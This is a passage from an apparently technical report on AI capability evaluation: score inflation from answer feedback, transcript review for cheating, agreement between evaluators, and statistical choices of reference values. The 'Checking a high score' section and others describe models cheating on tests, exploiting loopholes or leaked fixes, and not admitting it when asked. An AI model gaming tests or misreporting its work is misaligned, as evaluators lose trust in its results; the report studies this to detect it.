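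In that second case, part of the score comes from the answer key. The clearest example is a multiple-choice question with four options. If the model is told after each attempt whether it was right, it can answer every such question within four attempts by elimination alone. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so their results don't have this problem in its simplest form, but feedback still lets a model rule out candidate answers one by one. On this benchmark, it took 13 submissions with feedback to achieve 90 percent of the total gain.

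Software is a less clear case because users can write and run their own tests but don't have the benchmark's hidden tests, which sometimes require details that no user asked for. Feedback from the hidden tests may help a model meet the grader's specific requirements as well as fix the program. This could explain some of the extra gain on SWE-Bench Pro, although the experiment didn't examine it.

Whether the higher score is inflated therefore depends on what elicitation is permitted. Feedback should be allowed if the evaluator wants to know what an attacker with a working copy of the target could achieve, but not if the evaluator wants to know how well a model advises people who can't check its answers. In the second case, removing the feedback isn't enough, because the experiment still gave credit if any submitted answer was right, and the user would need a way to pick that answer. A small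 pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that another language model can sometimes pick it. On some benchmarks, letting a model choose among the answers recovered much of the score lost by counting only the first or last one. That gain is legitimate even for users without an answer key, since they could also have a model choose.

### Checking a high score

An evaluator can look for cheating in the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did during a run. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, which takes time and can delay publication. CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used language models as reviewers, as described in its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three reviewers each receive the transcript, the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. They rate their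 confidence that the model cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average of at least 5. People then confirm each instance of successful cheating.

Asking the tested model whether it cheated is much less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Reading a transcript also won't always show whether a model remembered a fix from training, because the model may write it down just as it would a fix it had worked out.

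Closing loopholes before the test is better than arguing afterwards about how to count the runs that used them. But an overly strict rule can also block legitimate methods, which increases the elicitation shortfall even as it removes inflation. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes new rules under which coding tests run entirely offline, while cyber tests allow software installation and access to a list of approved websites. CAISI had previously told models on CVE-Bench not to look up any additional information about the flaw. That also ruled out downloading the target's source code, which human researchers would normally do, so the new instructions allow it.

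If a second evaluator repeats a run and gets the same score, a reporting error or a lucky run becomes less likely. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 results on that benchmark to validate its own set-up. A successful repeat doesn't rule out leaked answers, because the second evaluator tests the same model on the same tasks and may get the same inflated score. The second evaluator's independence also matters. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it cautions readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

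Fresh tasks are the best check for answers seen in training and for scaffolds fitted to the old tasks. They need to be new to the model and absent from the web, since a model with internet access can find an answer published after its training ended. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately, which costs more than collecting them from public projects. New tasks may be harder than the old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the old score was inflated. The evaluator can test for this by giving both sets to people or to an older model that could not have seen either. If they score about the same on both sets and the newer model scores lower on the new one, leaked answers or overfitting are more likely explanations.

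None of these checks reveals how many results a developer or evaluator threw away. To show that, it has to disclose every run, including the versions and scaffolds it tried, and the reasons for excluding any results. Public transcripts help others verify such an account. Under its *Leaderboard integrity update*, Terminal-Bench now requires them for every successful attempt on its leaderboard, gives no credit for attempts that exploit a loophole, and removes dishonest submissions. Published transcripts can also expose problems nobody knew about at the time. After users of SWE-bench discovered that models could find future fixes in a project's history, they checked the stored records to see how much this had affected earlier scores.

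## Measuring agreement between evaluators

Most measures of agreement between evaluators record only the size of the gap between their scores. That works when evaluators follow the same fixed protocol, but when they are trying to find the most a model can do, the direction of the gap matters too.

### Published scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI ran eight models, each from a different developer, on the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond and compared its scores with published ones. Seven of the published scores came from the models' developers. Mistral had not published one, so Epoch AI used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed.

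| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch AI's standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
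| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if only chance separated the two scores. Epoch AI counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. It found no significant differences and concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

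Six of the seven self-reported scores are nevertheless higher than Epoch AI's. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, six or more would be higher about 6 percent of the time. The average difference for the seven is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0, so the true average could plausibly be from 1 point below Epoch AI's results to 3 points above. Seven models therefore provide only weak evidence that self-reported scores tend to be higher. The same proportion in a larger sample, 24 of 28 models, would be much stronger evidence, because 24 or more would be higher by chance only about 1 time in 11,000.

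The individual tests are weak too. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a difference has to exceed 5.3 points to be significant. If a developer's set-up really scored 3 points higher, the test would detect the difference only about one time in five.

The standard errors are also about the size one gets by treating the 198 questions as a random sample from a larger pool. If both parties used the same questions, an unusually easy or hard set would affect both scores, so it couldn't explain a gap between them. Comparing the answers question by question would therefore detect smaller differences. However, the test also ignores chance in the developer's score, which makes a gap look more significant than it is.

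A larger sample still wouldn't explain why developers reported higher scores. They might have elicited more of the model's ability, or their scores might be inflated. Epoch AI treats its own score as a strong estimate of the true one, so under its test a higher published score counts as an overestimate. If the two scores match, both parties may have fallen equally short of the model's full ability. Agreement on GPQA Diamond is also weak evidence of agreement on tests of agents, because GPQA Diamond is among the tests least affected by prompts and settings.

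### The public record

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It is a different project from the Evaluation Card that Jo and Wilson proposed. For 98.2 percent of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. Developers were the only source for 15.1 percent of pairs on agent benchmarks and 0.8 percent on safety benchmarks.

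Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5 percent (presumably percentage points) in 94 of 181 groups, or 51.9 percent. Among the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one party, only 7.2 percent exceeded this threshold. The rates may differ so much because many of the 900 pairs had no metric that two organisations had both reported. Neither rate applies to evaluators in general, since the models and benchmarks that attract several evaluators are unlikely to be typical.

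Reuel and colleagues note that their threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores chance. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 50 tasks. Two evaluators with identical set-ups would get scores more than 5 points apart about 60 percent of the time. On a benchmark with 5,000 such tasks, a gap of 4 points would almost certainly not be due to chance, but would be below the threshold.

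The warning is the same whichever organisation scored higher. It lists the settings that differed, which could help explain the gap, but most organisations had not recorded those settings.

### Rankings and single answers

A third way to measure agreement is to check whether two evaluators rank models in the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They checked some of their results against HELM, an earlier large benchmark study that included 14 of the same benchmarks and three of the same models.

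HELM set the temperature to 0 and put worked examples in the prompt, which also showed the model what form the answer should take. Desai and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and gave no examples. Two of their three models were chat versions of Llama 2, whereas HELM had tested the base versions.

Desai and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. It averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four, which they dropped. These averages are less informative than they look. With three models and no ties, the correlation can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), and two random rankings match one time in six. They also chose which free-text benchmarks to drop based on whether the model rankings disagreed with HELM's, so a low correlation on those four was inevitable.

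Rank correlation also doesn't detect differences that affect every model equally. If one evaluator's weak scaffold lowers every model's score by 20 points, its ranking still correlates perfectly with that of an evaluator that elicits well.

The individual answers were more informative. On one of the dropped benchmarks, Llama 2 70B gave no answer that the grader could score. Several benchmarks kept HELM's limit of 25 tokens per answer, which is enough for a model that has seen examples of short answers, but one that hasn't may use all 25 on an introduction. Another benchmark's prompt asks for a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 items need two, so a model that follows the instruction gets those items wrong. Desai and colleagues found that 47 of the models they tested failed all 52.

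They then compared the two studies item by item, recording whether both marked the model right, both marked it wrong, or they disagreed. On some benchmarks, such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the two studies nearly always agreed. On others, the disagreements ran mostly one way, with one study marking answers correct much more often than the other. This pattern points to a difference in prompting or grading, because chance would produce disagreements in both directions.

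### Joint tests by government institutes

An international network of government AI institutes has run exercises in which several members test the same model and then investigate why their results differ. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B.

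On GSM8K, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. Singapore measured a score of 89.9 percent, about 6 points below the United States. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found that the gap came from token limits and how their software extracted the final answer. After correcting this, Singapore measured 96.2 percent, compared with 96.4 for the United States and 94.8 for the United Kingdom.

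The institutes also tested the model on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Its F1 score combines precision and recall. Here the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0 | no | basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | no | basic | 77.5 |
| United States | 0 | yes | detailed | 82.7 |

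The American institute had spent extra time optimising its prompt for this test. A provider that used the median as the assigned value would give the American score a deviation of +5.2 and the British score a deviation of −4.2, although no institute had made a mistake. If the permitted methods include this kind of prompt, 82.7 is the most informative of the three scores. However, part of the gain may be specific to SQuAD2.0.

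An unsigned measure would show a gap of about 6 points on GSM8K and 9 points on SQuAD2.0. The first gap came largely from a fault that was later repaired, and the second came from a choice about how much effort to put into elicitation. The institutes could tell the two causes apart only because they had documented their settings and shared their logs. Singapore AISI recommends agreeing on methods in advance and reporting how a model performs across several prompting strategies.

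The network's third exercise included cyber tests on two openly available models, Model E and Model F. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the institutes started from a common baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then varied one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit produced almost no further successes, though UK AISI warns that stronger models may need more tokens.

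The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), shows that a model can often reach its token limit even when the limit has little effect on its score. On Cybench, Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failures, but giving it more tokens hardly raised its score because it kept pursuing unproductive approaches.

Setting the same temperature did not make the two models equally random. Model F also had settings that restricted it to its more likely next words, which may explain why Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures affected Model E more. UK AISI's summary mistakenly names Model F as the model whose accuracy fell.

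Agreement between the institutes could also have hidden a shared fault. Both models ran into bugs in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. UK AISI says these tasks could still be solved in other ways, but that the bugs may have lowered the success rates. If so, any institute that used the same environment would have confirmed the lower rates.

### Measures that keep the direction

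Evaluators can start by keeping the sign of each difference. Let u be an evaluator's elicitation shortfall, b its inflation and e its chance error, as before. The difference between the scores of evaluators A and B is then:

x_A − x_B = (u_B − u_A) + (b_A − b_B) + (e_A − e_B)

Suppose evaluators A and B test the same five models, and A's scores differ from B's by +6, +5, +7, +6 and +6 points. The average difference is 6 points with or without the signs. This probably means that B elicits less well than A or that A's scores are more inflated. If the differences are instead +6, −5, +7, −6 and −6, the average size is still 6 points, but the signed average is −0.8. The cause is then more likely to be chance or set-ups that suit different models.

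If both evaluators have checked their successes and removed the inflation, the signed average estimates how much larger B's shortfall is than A's. It doesn't measure any shortfall they share.

Evaluators can also compare scores at matched budgets. Suppose A reports 60 percent with a limit of 10 million tokens per task, and B reports 50 percent with a limit of 1 million. If A recorded how many tokens each success took, it can calculate its score at the lower limit without new runs by counting only the successes that used at most 1 million tokens. If that score is 51 percent, 9 points of the 10-point gap came from A's larger budget. Seah and colleagues used this method to estimate success rates at budgets from 10,000 to 5 million tokens.

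This shortcut assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. A model that is told its limit may submit an answer sooner, and the recalculated score will then be too low. Matching token budgets also leaves other differences in place. Both studies in the HELM comparison used the same 25-token limit, but it had a larger effect on models given no examples.

Evaluators that test at several budgets can compare whole capability curves. Suppose A gets the scores in the second column of this table. The other columns show three possible sets of results for B.

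| Token budget | A's score (%) | B on the same curve (%) | B always lower (%) | B ahead at first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 31 | 20 | 38 |
| 1 million | 45 | 44 | 35 | 46 |
| 10 million | 60 | not tested | 50 | 50 |

If B's results lie on the same curve but stop at 1 million tokens, the two evaluators' headline scores are 60 and 44 percent, but their results agree at the budgets both tested. If B is 10 points lower at every budget, the budget isn't the cause, and the evaluators should compare their scaffolds and prompts and look for faults. The horizontal distance between the curves shows how many more tokens B needs to match A's score. Based on interpolation on a logarithmic scale, B would need about 4.6 million tokens to reach the 45 percent that A gets with 1 million. If B is ahead at first and behind later, its set-up is better for small budgets and A's is better for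 large ones. A comparison at a single budget would have made one set-up look better at all budgets.

Some differences don't amount to a contradiction at all. Because a valid score is a lower bound, it contradicts another result only if that result includes a credible upper limit beneath it. Write L_A for A's lower bound and U_B for B's upper limit. The two results are compatible unless

L_A > U_B

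The lower bound and the upper limit must refer to the same tasks and permitted methods, and both must allow for chance. In the earlier example of five evaluators, the score of 68 percent gives a lower bound of about 58 percent after allowing for chance, provided that its successes are valid. Any of the other four scores can contradict that bound only if it comes with an upper limit.

Now suppose the evaluator that measured 47 percent has good evidence that its methods could have missed only a little, and sets an upper limit of 55 percent. The capability can't be both at least 58 percent and at most 55 percent, so at least one limit is wrong. Either the high score is inflated in a way the checks didn't catch, or the evaluator with the low score has overestimated how well it elicits the capability.

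Compatibility is a very lenient standard. A result of 5 percent would also be compatible with one of 68 percent if neither evaluator claimed an upper limit. Readers can use compatibility to check whether they have to reject one of two results, but the signed difference is a better guide to which evaluator elicited more.

### Comparing results task by task

Total scores hide which tasks each evaluator's set-up solved. Suppose A's set-up solves 60 of 100 tasks and B's solves 50. Here are two of the ways this could happen:

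| Result | B's successes all within A's | Successes partly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve the task | 50 | 40 |
| Only A solves it | 10 | 20 |
| Only B solves it | 0 | 10 |
| Neither solves it | 40 | 30 |

In the first case, B probably elicited less well, because A got the model to solve every task that B did and ten more. Any extra inflation in A's score must come from those ten tasks, so a reviewer should read their transcripts first. If the model found leaked answers to all ten in A's set-up, the valid scores are equal.

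In the second case, each evaluator succeeded on tasks where the other failed. If the successes are valid and not due to chance, A fell short on at least ten tasks despite its higher score. B may have a tool or prompt that A lacks, or a fault in A's software may have blocked those tasks. The model can do at least 70 of the tasks by one method or the other, which matters when choosing a reference value.

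The usual measures of item-by-item agreement stay the same if A's and B's results are swapped. The evaluators agree on 90 tasks in the first case and 70 in the second. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance given each evaluator's totals, is 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

To test whether one set-up is better, evaluators can look only at the tasks on which they disagree. If neither were better, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favor A or B. With 10 disagreements, a split of 10 to 0 in either direction would occur about 0.2 percent of the time. With 30, a split of 20 to 10 or more extreme in either direction would occur about 10 percent of the time. The same 10-point difference in scores is therefore strong evidence that A's set-up is better when the split is 10 to 0, but weak evidence when it is 20 to 10.

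### Repeated runs

Even with identical set-ups, two runs rarely solve exactly the same tasks. On Intercode, a set of 79 cyber tasks in the joint exercise, Model F solved 45 tasks (57 percent) in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did so for 39 (49 percent). Two evaluators who each ran one of these models once, using the same method, could therefore each have found successes that the other did not.

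A can run its own set-up twice to check how much of its disagreement with B is due to chance. Suppose its two runs disagree on 28 of the 100 tasks, with 14 solved only in the first run and 14 only in the second. Chance alone would then produce almost as many disagreements as the 30 between A and B. If A's two runs disagree on only four tasks, most of the 30 reflect a real difference between the set-ups.

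With more runs, the evaluators can examine single tasks. Take a task that A solved at first and B did not, and suppose that each then runs it ten times:

- A succeeds nine times and B never. Chance would almost never produce this, so the set-ups differ on this task.
- A succeeds four times and B three times. The model can do the task with either set-up, and B was unlucky the first time.
- A succeeds five times and B once. If the set-ups were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in seven, so the evaluators need more runs.

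An evaluator that tests many tasks this way will find a few large differences by chance, so it should confirm them with fresh runs.

Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in a model's overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five attempts may be enough to estimate that average, but they are too few to show that a model can't solve a particular task. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail five times in a row 33 percent of the time.

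Repeating the test doesn't rule out an inflated score, because a model that can look up the answer in evaluator A's set-up may succeed nine times out of ten by doing so.

### Settings that readers need

All these comparisons depend on knowing what each evaluator did. Before readers can interpret a difference, they need at least the following from both sides:

- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, and the company or interface through which the evaluator reached it;
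- the prompts, scaffold and tools, the reasoning setting and the temperature;
- the token budget, the limit on each answer, the number of attempts, any feedback, and the rule for deciding which answer counts;
- the tasks included, the grading method, and the treatment of crashes and cheating.

Academic papers seldom give all of this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming, obtained machine-readable full text for 4,766, and used a language model to extract the settings. The prompting strategy appeared in 71.9 percent of the full texts to which it applied, and the date of the test in 18.4 percent. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2 percent stated whether it was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6 percent stated whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052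 papers (1.18 percent) disclosed every setting that applied to them. That share rose from 0.6 percent for papers published in 2023 to 3.0 percent for those from early 2026.

Papers with accessible full text are not a random sample, and half of them are about medicine. The rates also describe academic papers, not reports from developers or government institutes. But the wider set of results that Reuel and colleagues examined has similar gaps. The token limit was missing for 95.6 percent of those results and the temperature for 93.9 percent, and no result on an agent benchmark included the limits on the run. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outside evaluator tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators recorded on average 16.6 percent of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers recorded none.

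When a paper doesn't report a setting, readers can't assume that the evaluator used a default. If one paper reports 50 percent with a command line and another reports 40 percent without mentioning tools, the second model may have had no tools, which would make its lower score a sign of weaker elicitation. It may also have had a command line and done worse, which would leave the gap unexplained.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist. Its three core items are the exact model version, the kind of capability claimed, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting these would take about two sentences in most papers and would by itself prevent many false comparisons between different models. For tests of agents, readers would also need to know the scaffold and the token budget.

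## Choosing the reference value

A proficiency test needs an assigned value to score evaluators against, as well as comparing them with one another. If capability is defined as the highest score that any permitted elicitation produces, the ideal assigned value is that maximum, C, but nobody knows C for a real model. An organiser has to estimate it from the reported scores, and the choice of estimation method can reverse the verdict on every evaluator.

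### When most results are too low

Thompson and colleagues accept a consensus when most results are unbiased and the results cluster around one clear peak, even if some laboratories disagree. The organiser can then use the median or a robust mean, which gives less weight to results far from the rest. But if most evaluators elicit poorly, a robust mean may give the least weight to the best result.

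The median can also barely move as evaluators adopt better elicitation, then jump once a majority have adopted it. Suppose 15 evaluators test a model that scores about 46 percent with a default scaffold and about 68 percent with a better one. When seven use the better scaffold, the median is still a default score. When an eighth switches, the median jumps by about 20 points, although the model hasn't changed.

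Thompson and colleagues warn that if most results are biased, laboratories with unbiased results may unfairly receive extreme z-scores. They think bias across a whole group is rare in chemistry, except in small groups where every laboratory uses the same method. AI evaluators who all run the same default scaffold are such a group.

The procedure that they recommend for finding a consensus is more cautious than the plain median in the earlier example, where five evaluators reported 41, 44, 46, 47 and 68 percent and σₚ was 5 points. Applied to those scores, it runs as follows:

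1. The organiser removes invalid results and extreme outliers, such as those more than 50 percent away from the median. That range is 23 to 69, so the score of 68 just stays in.
2. The organiser calculates a robust mean and a robust standard deviation, which are about 48 and 8.4. The standard deviation is more than 1.2 times σₚ, so the scatter is too wide to accept the mean straight away.
3. The organiser smooths the results into a curve and looks for separate peaks. There is one in the mid-40s and one at 68. The second contains a fifth of the results, far more than the 5 percent or so that the organiser could dismiss as outliers.
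4. The organiser looks for independent information, such as details of the methods, that shows which peak is correct. If there is some, that peak becomes the assigned value. If there isn't, the organiser abandons the consensus and gives nobody a score.

Under these rules, the organiser would have had to find out how the evaluator that reported 68 percent got its result, instead of giving it a z-score of 4.4. For AI models, the independent information is the scaffolds, the budgets and the transcripts. If these show that the successes are valid and the methods were permitted, 68 percent is the better reference value for C, even though only one evaluator reported it.

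A reference value from outside the group would avoid the problem. *Appropriate Statistical Techniques considering degree of contamination of the PT results* (Tholen and Robouch, 2023) describes the ideal assigned value as independent of the participants and traceable, meaning that documented comparisons link it to a recognised standard. If a scheme can't achieve that, the paper recommends having a traceable result among the participants' results as a check on bias. No such standard exists for the maximum performance of an ordinary AI model. The closest substitute is the result from an evaluator that puts far more work into elicitation than the others.

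### Taking the highest score

With 68 percent as the assigned value, evaluator E gets a z-score of 0 and the other four get −5.4, −4.8, −4.4 and −4.2, so all four now fail. This is right if E's successes are valid and the aim was to find the maximum. But if E's grading software accepted wrong answers, four sound results have failed because of one faulty one. A single bad result can distort a maximum, while a median can withstand bad results from almost half the participants, so the organiser has to check the successes before taking the maximum.

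Epoch AI's Capabilities Index places 264 models on a single scale based on their scores on 59 benchmarks. If a model has several scores on the same benchmark because it ran at different reasoning efforts or through different hosts, the index takes the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This also protects the index against some faults. For example, if one host cuts answers short, its low score has no effect as long as another host ran the model properly.

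The highest score is still too low if nobody has tried a good scaffold. A model's best scores on different benchmarks may also come from different set-ups. For 14 of the benchmarks, the index relies on scores reported by developers. Epoch AI combines scores only for models with the same name and release date, so that a later version's improvement doesn't count for an earlier one. It also drops models with fewer than four benchmark scores because the estimates would be too uncertain. Neither rule removes the advantage a model gets from having more runs, and so more chances of a lucky score.

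Luck biases the maximum even when no result is inflated. Suppose several evaluators elicit equally well, so that each would average 50 percent over many tests. Each runs one test with a standard error of 5 points, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. With five evaluators, the chance that at least one scores above 50 is 31 in 32. The expected highest score rises with the number of evaluators:

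| Evaluators | Expected highest score (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 52.8 |
| 5 | 55.8 |
| 10 | 57.7 |
| 20 | 59.3 |

The median of the same scores would average 50, so the maximum is a better reference value only when the evaluators' shortfalls differ enough to outweigh this bias.

Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it for public leaderboards, where the winner is a model rather than an evaluator. On SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries had attempted 500 tasks, two leaders tied at 79.2 percent, with an estimated bias of 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in that leaderboard's top score in 2025 were smaller than that bias. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated bias ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

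### Correcting for luck

An organiser can replace the highest score with a lower confidence limit, a value that the true score probably exceeds. For 68 percent on 100 independently sampled tasks, the standard error is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 100) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points

The one-sided 95 percent lower limit is 1.645 standard errors below the score, at about 60 percent. Limits calculated this way are too high about 1 time in 20. The figure of about 58 percent in the earlier comparison came from a two-sided interval.

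That calculation assumes the organiser chose evaluator E before seeing any results. In fact, the organiser picked E because it had the highest of five scores, which makes it more likely that luck raised E's score. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. The organiser calculates each of the five limits so that it is wrong at most 1 percent of the time, and the chance that any of them is wrong is then at most 5 percent. Each limit is then 2.33 standard errors below the score, which lowers E's limit to about 57 percent. If E had itself tried 20 scaffolds on these tasks and reported only the best, there would be 24 candidates (E's 20 and the other four evaluators' scores), and E's limit would be about 55 percent.

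*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) points out that the Bonferroni correction works however the candidates' errors are related, as long as each separate interval is valid. The paper also proposes a method that corrects less when one candidate stands out. That method wouldn't raise the lower limit in this example, because with only 100 tasks each score has a corrected margin of about 12 points on either side, and even a lead of 21 points isn't large enough. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gets shorter intervals by adding some randomness to the choice of winner, but this occasionally selects a candidate that didn't have the highest score.

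All these limits treat the 100 tasks as a random sample from a larger pool. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides chance error into data noise, which depends on which questions are in the test, and prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. If five evaluators use the same tasks, an easy selection raises all their scores and doesn't help any one of them score higher than the others. If this shared luck accounts for half the variance in the scores of the five equally good evaluators, the expected highest score is 54.1 percent instead of 55.8.

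When evaluators share a task set, the lower limit also depends on whether the claim covers only those tasks or the larger pool. Suppose E repeats its test of 100 tasks ten times and averages 68 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. After correcting for five evaluators, the limit is about 66 percent for a claim about these tasks only, but about 59 percent for the larger pool, because more runs on the same tasks don't reduce the data noise. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise when two models were compared on the same questions, so repeated runs can be very useful for showing which of two set-ups is better.

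Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's luck by resampling the tasks, which takes account of the shared task set. For SWE-bench Verified, the steps are:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Score every entry on the drawn tasks and find the winner.
3. Subtract that entry's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw. On average, the difference measures how much luck helped it to win.
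4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because chance errors are smaller on the full set.

The draws have to be smaller than the full set, or the method would treat small chance gaps between the original scores as real differences. To test the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the entries on half the tasks and checked their scores on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, and it doesn't remove inflation or make up for weak elicitation.

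*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) refines the earlier remedy of choosing a set-up on some tasks and scoring it on others. It splits the tasks many times to make fuller use of a limited number. In each split, the first part determines how much weight each set-up on a fixed shortlist gets, and the second part supplies the scores. The average over all splits estimates how well this way of choosing works on new tasks. In the paper's main experiments the weights were nearly equal, which wouldn't suit an organiser looking for a maximum. With the five scores in the example, the best set-up would get a weight of only 24 percent, and the estimate would be about 50. The organiser would have to change the weighting so that the best set-up got nearly all the weight.

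### Combining several lower bounds

Economists have a similar problem when several imperfect sources each put limits on one unknown quantity. In work on wages, for example, they never observe what someone would have earned with a different education, so the data may give only a range. *Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2009) considers a quantity that must lie within every range in a set, and therefore between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

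For C, the lower bounds are the model's true average scores under the permitted set-ups. An evaluator only has estimates of them, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore adjust every estimate for its uncertainty before taking the maximum:

L = max (xᵢ − k·sᵢ), taken over all set-ups i

Here xᵢ is the score under set-up i, sᵢ is its standard error, and k depends on the number of set-ups, how their errors are related and how much confidence the organiser wants. For the five scores, assuming independent errors, a k of 2.32 gives a 95 percent lower limit of about 57, almost the same as the Bonferroni correction gives. A k of 1.13 gives a central estimate of about 63, which falls at or below the true highest lower bound at least half the time. Chernozhukov and colleagues aim for this property because an unbiased estimate is generally impossible. Their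 full method also excludes candidates that are clearly not the highest, which allows a smaller k.

Adjusting scores before taking the maximum matters when some are much less certain than others. Suppose a sixth evaluator tests the model on only 20 tasks and the model solves 15, or 75 percent. This is now the highest unadjusted score, but after adjustment for six set-ups its lower limit is 52 percent. Evaluator E's score of 68 percent has a lower limit of 57 percent, so E's result remains the reference.

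The method assumes that the scores are not systematically inflated, the standard errors are sound, and the errors are roughly normally distributed. All the set-ups must also use the same tasks and stay within the permitted elicitation. The method gives an upper limit on C only if some evaluator can supply one. If the adjusted lower limit is above the adjusted upper limit, at least one of the assumptions is probably false.

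### Inferring the shortfall from the spread

All the methods so far estimate the best result among the set-ups that someone tested. A stochastic frontier model tries to estimate C itself, even if every evaluator fell short of it. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977) developed it for firms in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*. Inefficiency can only push a firm's output below the frontier, which is the maximum output for its inputs, while luck, such as the weather on a farm, can push it either way. Earlier methods placed the frontier so that no firm was above it, which made it extremely sensitive to outliers. Some researchers then let a fixed share of firms lie above the frontier, but they chose the share arbitrarily.

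For AI scores without inflation, the model is the earlier equation x = C − u + e, with shortfall u and chance error e. Aigner and colleagues assume that u and e are independent, that e follows a normal distribution, and that u follows one half of a normal distribution, so small shortfalls are the most common and large ones are rare. The average shortfall is about 0.8σᵤ, where σᵤ is the parameter that sets the size of the shortfalls. The shortfalls give the scores a longer tail on the low side. The average cubed deviation from the mean, a measure of this asymmetry, is about −0.22σᵤ³.

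An analyst can use these formulas to work backwards from the scores to C. Suppose a large number of scores average 60 percent, with an average cubed deviation of −218. Then σᵤ is about 10, the average shortfall is 8 points, and C is about 68 percent. Aigner and colleagues mainly use maximum likelihood, which fits the whole distribution but also separates shortfalls from luck by the distribution's shape.

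The model fails on the five scores in the example because it assumes that most evaluators come close to the maximum. Four of the scores are close together and one is far above them, so the long tail is on the high side. The model would therefore estimate no shortfall and put C at the plain average, 49 percent. Like a z-score based on the participants' average, it also can't detect a shortfall that everyone shares. Inflation adds a tail on the high side, which can cancel out the low-side tail that shortfalls produce.

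Even when its assumptions hold, the model needs many results. Aigner and colleagues simulated 50 observations at a time with a true frontier of 1. In one set of simulations, the average estimate was 0.88 when the shortfalls were large relative to chance. When they were small, it was 0.55, little better than the plain average of the observations, which would be about 0.49. Using 100 observations did not noticeably improve the estimates. Few AI models have close to 50 independent evaluators.

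### Pooling successes by task

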